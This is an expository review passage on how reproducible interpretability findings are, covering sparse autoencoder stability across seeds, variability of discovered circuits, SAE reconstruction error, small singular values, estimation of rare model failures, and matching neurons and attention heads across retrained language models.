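If each feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for it, and a larger dictionary covers rarer features. If a common feature is a manifold, each additional latent used to cover it may reduce the loss a little, and this reduction can be larger than the one from covering a rare feature for the first time. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single manifold took up most of the remaining latents.

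Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this tiling happens in real models. Their SAEs tiled circles of fixed radius, but stopped tiling early when the points' distance from the centre also varied. Real activations may be more like the second case.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency between seeds a standard test and that high consistency is achievable. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs on language model activations. They also cite a theorem on when a dictionary is unique, which requires that the SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with k active latents and that no two different combinations of k latents produce the same activation.

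Their experiment on artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, came close to these conditions. TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, while SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients reached 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse order on language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

The theorem's conditions probably don't hold for language models. Nobody knows the right number of latents or of active latents for a language model. Any three latents in one plane also violate the second condition, because one of them is a combination of the other two. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active, the theorem would use more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

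Other remedies change the SAE so that fewer dictionaries are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. In JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays off below it.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Unstable | Stable | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62% | 88.4% |
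| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 2.8% | 72% | 87.6% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 81% | 83.3% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it leaves about one and a half times as much variation unexplained as TopK does. HierarchicalTopK comes much closer to TopK on this measure. The related Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct each activation from the first part of its dictionary, then from successively larger parts that include the first, up to the whole dictionary. This orders the latents and pushes the early ones toward representing general properties. HierarchicalTopK applies the nesting to the active latents instead, so the strongest few must reconstruct the activation well on their own. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a study in which ordering the dictionary improved agreement between seeds.

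Archetypal SAEs restrict the dictionary further by tying each latent to typical examples from the training data. Their developers used them to get more stable dictionaries for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text but couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

Pooling avoids most of this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary TopK SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. Explanations of its latents scored slightly better in an automatic test (0.85 compared with 0.82), but the dictionary did slightly worse in two tests of removing a chosen concept. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Some latents also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests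 that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that checking whether a dictionary's latents make sense isn't enough to validate it. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, and they tested how well the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

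In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. They fell nearly to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared. One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and random layers largely preserve this structure. The latents of random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

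The reproducibility of SAE latents differed sharply between a trained network and a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but the explanations still scored well. In the trained GPT-2, a large group of latents stayed stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. This is good evidence that stable latents depend on something the network learned, although it comes from one small model.

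### What a missing latent says about the network

When a latent fails to reappear in a second SAE, the network may still contain its direction. The second SAE may have used its limited number of latents on something else, as the smaller dictionary did with "make sure", or it may have described the same region with other axes. The latent may also have been an accident of the first training run that the network never used. Comparing directions can't separate these cases, but changing the network's activations along the latent's direction can, because an effect on the output is real no matter how many other SAEs missed the latent.

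A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a feature, so finding no dangerous features in a dictionary is also poor evidence that a model is safe. Results at a coarser level can still be stable when individual latents differ between SAEs. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. The average similarity between matched latents was only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the networks were retrained.

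Finding the same latent in two SAEs is also limited evidence. The matched latents that Lim and colleagues studied fire on the same tokens, but nobody tested whether they play the same causal role. The main seed studies also gave every SAE the same data in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries more alike. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped an earlier study match latents between layers.

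Agreement between SAEs trained on the same network is the baseline for comparing SAEs across networks. Suppose that 60 percent of latents match between SAEs trained on two different networks. This is evidence that the networks differ if two SAEs trained on the first network match on 90 percent of their latents, but not if they also match on only 60 percent. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several networks at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match, but that dictionary still comes from a single training run.

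## Whether circuit analyses of one network agree

The circuits found in a network also depend on how the analysis is done, and finding a circuit involves more choices than training an SAE. Researchers have tested how much these choices matter by repeating the search on the same network with different prompts or settings.

### How to find a circuit

Many of these studies use a task called indirect object identification. The network reads a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers collect many of these prompts and choose a metric, such as how much higher the network scores "Anna" than "Tom". They also write a corrupted version of each prompt, for instance with different names.

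They then treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 32,491 edges in the usual version of this graph. To score an edge, researchers run the network on the clean prompt but give that one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The score is the resulting change in the metric:

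S = Y(with the edge corrupted) − Y(clean)

If the lead of "Anna" over "Tom" falls from 3 to 1, the edge's score is −2. Researchers average each edge's scores over all prompts, and the edges whose effects exceed a threshold form the circuit. To check the circuit, they ablate the other edges, for example by setting their values to zero or an average, and test whether the network still gives the same answers.

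Exact scores require tens of thousands of runs for every prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes the usual approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that value. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted state. Suppose the metric is the square of the edge's value, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The true change is 1 − 9 = −8. EAP uses the gradient at 3, which is 6, and gets 6 × (−2) = −12. EAP-IG averages the gradients at 3, 2 and 1, which are 6, 4 and 2, and gets 4 × (−2) = −8. In a real network, EAP-IG is usually inexact too.

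### Many explanations of one small network

Even with exact scores and unlimited prompts, more than one circuit in a network may explain how it performs a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check almost every possibility. The networks computed logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, each of 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on its own.

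Méloux and colleagues also found that each circuit had, on average, 536 interpretations, meaning consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 1.5.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To confirm a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tested two XOR algorithms on the same network and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different mappings in total. Intervening on a network is usually the strongest evidence for a circuit, but here it didn't distinguish between the two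 algorithms.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer spare components.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single edge count as different. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so few observations can rule an explanation out. Language models receive far more varied inputs, which might rule out more explanations, but they also have many more parts that could form alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may be different, but argue that somebody would have to show why. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the network's answers, since any of the 85 circuits can do that, but someone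 who wants to disable a behaviour by removing one circuit needs to know whether another could take over.

### Noise and rephrased prompts

Noise also affects circuit searches in language models. In their later study, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts in GPT-2 small was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this noise tenfold, but an edge close to the threshold can still be in the circuit for one set of prompts and not for another.

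They then repeated the EAP-IG search with different prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Besides indirect object identification, the tasks were choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun and completing a year so that it is later than a given one. They measured how far two circuits overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one)

Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The circuit error in the following table is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the whole network give different answers.

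| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Rephrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Rephrasing the prompts left most of a typical circuit unchanged. This result isn't strictly comparable with the other two results because it leaves out the verb task, for which the researchers had no rephrased prompts. It is also unclear why resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones did, since both should change a simple average by about the same amount if the sets are the same size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8, and these circuits fall far below that threshold.

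Changing the method could have larger effects. The researchers applied seven versions of it to the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each result with the median circuit. On the year task, the median circuit had 28 edges and another had 10. They shared only 3, although each matched the network's answers on about 80 percent of prompts. On indirect object identification, a circuit of 9 edges shared only one with the median circuit of 6. But these two circuits gave a different answer from the network on 69 percent of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the network's answers.

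More prompts and better approximations can reduce the noise, but they can't help researchers choose between circuits that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't separate these two causes of disagreement.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many more of the analyst's choices at once. One motive was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work, and two competent analysts ought to file compatible accounts. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for its indirect object circuit while varying seven choices: the scoring method, the edge ablation method, the prompt corruption method, the metric, the threshold, the prompt template and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main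 analysis. The analysis covered 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.04. Two random circuits of 200 edges would overlap by about 0.003, so the agreement was above chance but very small.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.001 with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Mahale's counts for each size imply that in 47 percent of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits the overlap to 0.04. The low median is therefore weak evidence that different analyses found different mechanisms. The combination of ablation and corruption methods accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size.

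Mahale also summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73 percent of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. Without the restriction to equal sizes, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every part of the network and all get the same statement.

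To compare what the circuits do, Mahale recorded which prompts each one answered correctly. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 means that two circuits agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism. But a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of this size were right about 51 percent of the time. If the choice is between two names, that is hardly better than guessing, and random guesses don't agree beyond chance either. The most accurate groups of circuits were right about 95 percent of the time, so they agreed on most answers and differed mainly in which few prompts they got wrong. This difference is real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they use different mechanisms.

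Using the same metric throughout lowered the share of conflicting statements from 73 to 59 percent, more than fixing any other single choice did. Fixing the prompt template lowered it by less than one percentage point, so rewording the prompt mattered little here too. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whom Mahale cites, found structurally different circuits when they varied the prompts within one task, but concluded that these circuits carried out the same computation.

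Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and one of its four metrics produced 52 percent of the circuits. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but hadn't done so by August 2026.

### Keeping only what survives a vote

Other researchers have looked for ways to make circuits more stable. They report results for different "seeds", but these seeds only select prompts or subsets of examples, as Mahale's did. Nobody retrained the network, so the results don't show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

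In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from the dataset with probability p, search for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. The final circuit contains only the components that appear in more than a fraction τ of the 1,000 resulting circuits.

Voting limits the influence of any one example. With p = 0.6, an added example is missing from 60 percent of the subsets, so it can change at most 40 percent of the votes. A component that had 95 percent would still have at least 55 percent, which is a majority. Two added examples are both missing from only 36 percent of the subsets, so together they could overturn the majority. In general, the majority is safe against r additions, deletions or replacements if

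pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

A higher p makes the guarantee stronger. For the year task in GPT-2 small, the guarantee protects against 50 edits when p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9. But the dataset contained only 100 prompts, so the average subset had one prompt.

The proof also does not support Anani and colleagues' claim that the circuit stays the same after any permitted edits. They prove only that each of its components keeps a majority of the votes. A component whose share fell from 96 to 56 percent would keep its majority but drop out of a circuit with a 95 percent threshold.

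When the researchers repeated the procedure with 40 seeds on ImageNet, the circuits for any one class of image always overlapped by more than 0.95. This figure isn't comparable with the overlaps for language models above, because these circuits were bound to be nearly identical. The seeds changed only the random deletions, always from the same images, and with 1,000 votes the standard error of a 95 percent share is only 0.7 percentage points. In a harder test, the researchers searched again with unusual or distorted images. The circuits changed more, but in most cases those chosen by vote still overlapped more than ordinary ones did.

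Voting also made the circuits smaller. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the voted circuits had 38 to 75 percent fewer edges than the best EAP-IG circuits and still answered every ordinary test prompt correctly. The edges that voting removed were unnecessary for these answers, although they might matter for another observable.

### Averages of unstable parts

Combining a circuit's parts into one vector is another way to get a more stable result. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to make some behaviour more or less likely. Its circuits connect SAE latents in different layers, with an edge between two latents if they are active on the same prompts and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. *CircuitSteer* compares prompts that show the target behaviour with contrast prompts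 that don't, and keeps the 30 edges most specific to that behaviour. These edges record association, and the paper doesn't test whether each one has a causal effect. The steering vector for a layer is the average direction of the circuit's latents in that layer.

The researchers drew two sets of prompts for Gemma 2 2B and compared the results. The edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxic language and by 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The steering vectors were more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

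An average is often more stable than its parts because what the parts have in common adds up, while their differences partly cancel. Suppose two circuits each have 10 latents in a layer and share 7 of them. The overlap between the two sets is 7/13, or 0.54. If all the latents' directions are at right angles, the averages of the two sets have a similarity of 0.70. If any two different latents have a similarity of 0.3, the averages have a similarity of 0.94, but they would have a similarity of 0.81 even if the circuits shared no latents. Averaging can therefore produce a high similarity between circuits that are not alike, by removing their differences.

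Saadatinia and colleagues found less agreement in their other comparisons. They randomly redrew the prompts twice, and the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by an average of 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy. The vectors had similarities of 0.83 and 0.77 to the originals, and their effects on behaviour were nearly unchanged.

Replacing only the contrast prompts with unrelated web text changed the circuits even more. The new toxicity circuit had an edge overlap of 0.07 with the original, yet its steering vectors still reduced toxicity. For sycophancy, where the target prompts were multiple-choice questions, the same replacement produced steering vectors that had no effect. The contrast prompts help define the behaviour that the circuit explains, so changing them can change which behaviour is being analysed, while rephrasing a prompt usually does not.

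For someone who only wants to reduce toxic language, the steering vector is a better coarse variable than the list of edges because it is more stable and has a measured effect.

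## How much the left-out detail matters

Dictionaries and circuits that change from one analysis to the next could still describe a network well at a coarse level if the detail they leave out has little effect on its behaviour. Researchers can check this by removing or disturbing that detail and measuring how the behaviour changes. Masking unstable latents in GPT-2 was one such test. A more general test removes everything that an SAE doesn't capture.

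### Running a network on reconstructions

In the replacement test, researchers run a language model up to the layer where they trained an SAE, swap each activation x for the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and let the later layers continue from there. The rise in loss shows how much those layers needed the missing part, x − x̂. Researchers often report it as the share of loss recovered:

R = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

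L_ablated is the loss after the layer's activations are removed, for example by setting them to zero. This baseline is very easy to beat, because removing a layer's activations usually ruins the model. If a model's loss is 3 originally, 3.2 with the SAE and 10 after ablation, R is 97 percent, which is a high score. But if doubling the training compute would lower this model's loss by 0.1, the rise of 0.2 is as bad as training with only a quarter of the compute.

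The direction of the missing part matters as well as its size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an earlier finding that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that this difference disappears when the comparison is a step from one real activation toward another. Random noise therefore seems to harm models less than changes that resemble real differences between inputs, and adding random noise to the omitted detail is too weak a test of whether it matters.

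### Structure in the error

SAE errors can be partly predicted from the activations, which would be impossible if they were pure noise. Engels and colleagues showed this for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the best linear map from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar fit explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length.

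If an SAE has not learned some direction, the error this causes is a linear function of the activation. For example, if the SAE reproduces the first two coordinates of an activation and ignores the third, the activation (2, 1, 4) has the error (0, 0, 4) and (1, 5, −2) has the error (0, 0, −2). A larger dictionary could include a latent for the third coordinate. But if the error depended on the product of the first two coordinates, no linear map of the activation could fully predict it, and adding one more direction might not remove it.

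When the dictionary grew but the number of active latents stayed fixed, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models and shrank somewhat in other layers. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' 2024 finding that reconstruction error approaches a constant above zero as SAEs grow, which Engels and colleagues took as their starting point. If the trend continues, a larger dictionary alone can't make the error arbitrarily small. Allowing more active latents reduces the non-linear part of the error, but it makes the description longer and, according to the seed studies, less reproducible.

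Engels and colleagues think the non-linear part probably doesn't consist of features the SAE has yet to learn. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the SAEs left 59 percent of the variation unexplained in the non-linear part and 54 percent in the linear part. The latents for the non-linear part were also slightly harder to interpret. Both differences are small and come from a single original SAE.

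The evidence that the model uses both parts of the error is more direct. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size. Searching harder for the best combination of latents reduced the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5 percent but left the non-linear part almost unchanged.

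Large SAEs also have high error on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on a token quite well by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a constant. This helps researchers forecast how a larger SAE will perform, but it also means the remaining error is concentrated on particular inputs, where it could be much larger than average.

### How much a small circuit reproduces

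A circuit leaves out far more than an SAE does, since it keeps only the parts that matter for one task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct form. If m is this preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

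F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the preference when every part has its average value. If the whole network's preference is 2, the circuit's is 1.5 and the empty circuit's is 0, the faithfulness is 0.75.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the network's preference, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half of it. But some nodes in the smaller circuits were SAE errors, each a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed at that point. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the smaller circuits an unfair advantage, so they repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

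SAE errors were important even though they made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations. But the errors alone were not enough for the model to do the task. Ablating just a few nodes of the circuit eliminated the model's performance, even when all the SAE errors stayed in place.

Circuits small enough for a person to read reproduce less of the network's behaviour. Marks and colleagues analysed an 86-node circuit by hand and found a plausible algorithm in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries this information past the intervening clause, and promotes the matching verb form. The algorithm may correctly describe the circuit, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so most of the network's preference for the matching verb form came from parts outside it.

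Even a circuit with high faithfulness can behave differently from the whole network on individual prompts, because faithfulness compares averages. If the whole network has a preference of 2 on every prompt, and a circuit has a preference of 5 on half the prompts and −1 on the others, both average 2. The circuit's faithfulness is then a perfect 1, although it gets the verb wrong half the time.

### Small weights with large effects

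Another way to simplify a network is to drop the weakest directions in its weight matrices. A matrix splits its input into components along perpendicular directions, multiplies each by a number called a singular value, and outputs the results along new perpendicular directions. The weakest directions are those with the smallest singular values, and dropping them is a common way to compress a matrix because it changes the weights as little as possible.

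Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether small singular values can be safely removed. They sorted the singular values of each weight matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of the same type. In the language model Pythia-410M, removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the MLP layers, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups.

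A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the activations along it are large. A singular value of 0.1 and an activation of 50 contribute 5 to the output, while a singular value of 1 and an activation of 2 contribute only 2. Judging a direction by its singular value alone misses this because it ignores the activations. Principal component analysis has the opposite problem, since it ignores the weights. Staats and colleagues found that the directions with unusually small singular values often line up with principal components of the activations. Their measure of overlap doesn't distinguish high-variance components from low-variance ones, so it remains a guess that these directions matter because their activations are large.

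Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the model's final accuracy, but removing them afterward sharply reduced it. According to the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. A cutoff that is safe at one stage of training may therefore not be safe at a later one. The experiment doesn't prove that the small values were useless before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may have repaired the damage from removing them. The researchers also warn that compressing a model could undo its safety training, which is plausible, but a question-answering test can't establish it.

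Whether the weakest directions matter can also depend on what is measured. *Shortcuts in the Tail* drops the smallest singular values of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Across three models and four classification tasks, this lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, so judged by accuracy alone, the dropped directions would seem to do almost nothing. But dropping them also made the models rely less on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. On one dataset, the performance gap that indicates this reliance shrank by up to a factor of five.

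### From an average to a bound

Most of these tests report averages, but scale separation requires a bound ε that holds even in rare cases. Greenspan and colleagues argue that current interpretability tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss, because their developers optimise them for accurate reconstruction or for readability.

Consider a component that is active on one input in 100,000, and suppose that leaving it out raises the loss on that input by 5. The average loss rises by

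5 × 1/100,000 = 0.00005

which almost any researcher would ignore. But the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a rise of 5 divides this probability by about 148. A model that was 90 percent sure of the right token now gives it a probability of 0.6 percent, and will almost certainly produce something else.

A test on 3,000 random inputs has a 3 percent chance of including such a case. A researcher would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A service that handles a million requests a day would receive about ten a day, and a user who knew what activates the component could trigger it at will.

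The average does provide some information. If leaving out the detail never lowers the loss, Markov's inequality gives

share of inputs on which the loss rises by at least ε ≤ (average rise) / ε

If the loss rises by 0.00005 on average and never falls on any input, it can rise by 0.01 or more on at most one input in 200, and by 5 or more on at most one in 100,000. A single rise can still be large, since the same average allows a rise of 50 on one input in a million. Leaving out the detail can easily lower the loss on some inputs, and then these limits no longer apply, because the decreases can offset larger or more frequent rises in the average.

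### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

A weaker goal is to estimate how often a failure occurs when it is too rare to show up in random tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens that a model produces on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs.

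One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. A researcher can generate inputs that contain the word half the time and count each failure as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure, so the average over all the generated inputs is the correct one in a million. To do this, the researcher must first find the word. Wu and Hilton used gradients to guide the search, but no search would work on a model that computes a secure cryptographic hash of its input, because finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible. One can still estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the hash function's outputs as random.

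Their other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. One version records the activations just before the output, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, the same kind of assumption under which the clock's errors average out.

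Importance sampling gave the better estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they had first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the unadjusted estimates on the same models. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

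Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the rare event in stages, since nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. At each stage, it keeps the simulated activations that came closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies slightly. The estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better than theirs. That comparison is more relevant to a safety test, although a method that tends to overestimate still does not guarantee an upper limit.

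These methods could in principle test a coarse description by running the full network and its simplified version on the same inputs and estimating how often their outputs differ by more than ε. This would be a step towards the probabilistic version of scale separation that Greenspan and colleagues consider attainable, but Wu and Hilton didn't try it. The estimate would also depend on the distribution of inputs. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in the test, a failure with a probability of one in a billion in the test has a probability of at most one in a million in use. No such limit holds if an attacker chooses the inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, but the failures that matter could then be even rarer and harder to estimate.

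The experiments are also much simpler than the problem they are meant to solve. Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently of the others, so most of their inputs were not meaningful text, and each failure consisted of a single token. They point out that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, whereas the failures that worry them would happen over long stretches of text or through a model's actions in the world.

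## Retraining the same language model from a new random start

The last three sections mostly compared different analyses of the same network. Retraining from a new seed changes the network, so to check whether a circuit reappears, researchers first have to work out which parts of the two networks correspond.

### Why weights can't be compared one by one

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

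h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 3h₁ + h₂

A second training run might arrive at the same function with the neurons in the opposite order:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + 3h₂

Both networks give the same output for every input, although four of their six weights differ. For the inputs 2 and 1, for example, both give 6. If we average the two networks weight by weight, the resulting network gives 8 for those inputs.

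This freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the number of possible orderings has more than 9,000 digits. The 12 attention heads in a layer can also be reordered, because the layer adds their outputs. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is therefore no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two runs. The order of the layers does matter, because each layer uses the output of earlier ones.

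The weights inside an attention head can also differ without changing what the head computes. A head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so applying the same rotation to all its queries and keys leaves every score unchanged.

Researchers avoid these problems by comparing what the parts do on the same text. They can record a neuron's activation on every token, or a head's attention pattern, which is a table where each row shows how much weight the head gives to one token and each token before it when processing that token. The rows and columns stand for tokens, so they mean the same thing in every network.

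### Few neurons have a counterpart

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one model, looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

The best of tens of thousands of candidates may correlate well by luck, so they subtracted a baseline. They replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again. The resulting score is

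excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its score exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 percent, met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.2 percent, in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them.

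Universal neurons were often easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to medical texts, or to any token that followed a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that ablating universal neurons significantly raised the loss.

The models may still represent the same features with the other 95 to 99 percent of their neurons. Two networks can share a feature without having any neuron in common if they store it along a direction that involves many neurons, as superposition suggests. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most behaviour.

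The neurons were much more alike as a population. Gurnee and colleagues examined how each neuron affects the prediction of the next token. From about halfway through the layers of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a related group of tokens more likely became increasingly common. Near the last layer, neurons that make such a group less likely outnumbered them. This pattern was almost the same for all five seeds. It fits what the theory of wide networks predicts about the share of neurons with each function.

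### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 language models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP layers or none, and either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained each of the 24 configurations 50 times, on 2 billion tokens. The other two were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, one using Adam and the other AdamW, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

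They picked one run of each configuration as the anchor and compared its heads with those of the other runs on 100 short prompts. Let A be a head's attention pattern on a prompt, written out as one long list of numbers. For a head h in the anchor and a candidate h′ in the same layer of another run, they calculated

s(h, h′) = average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_h′)

S(h) = average over the other runs of the largest s(h, h′)

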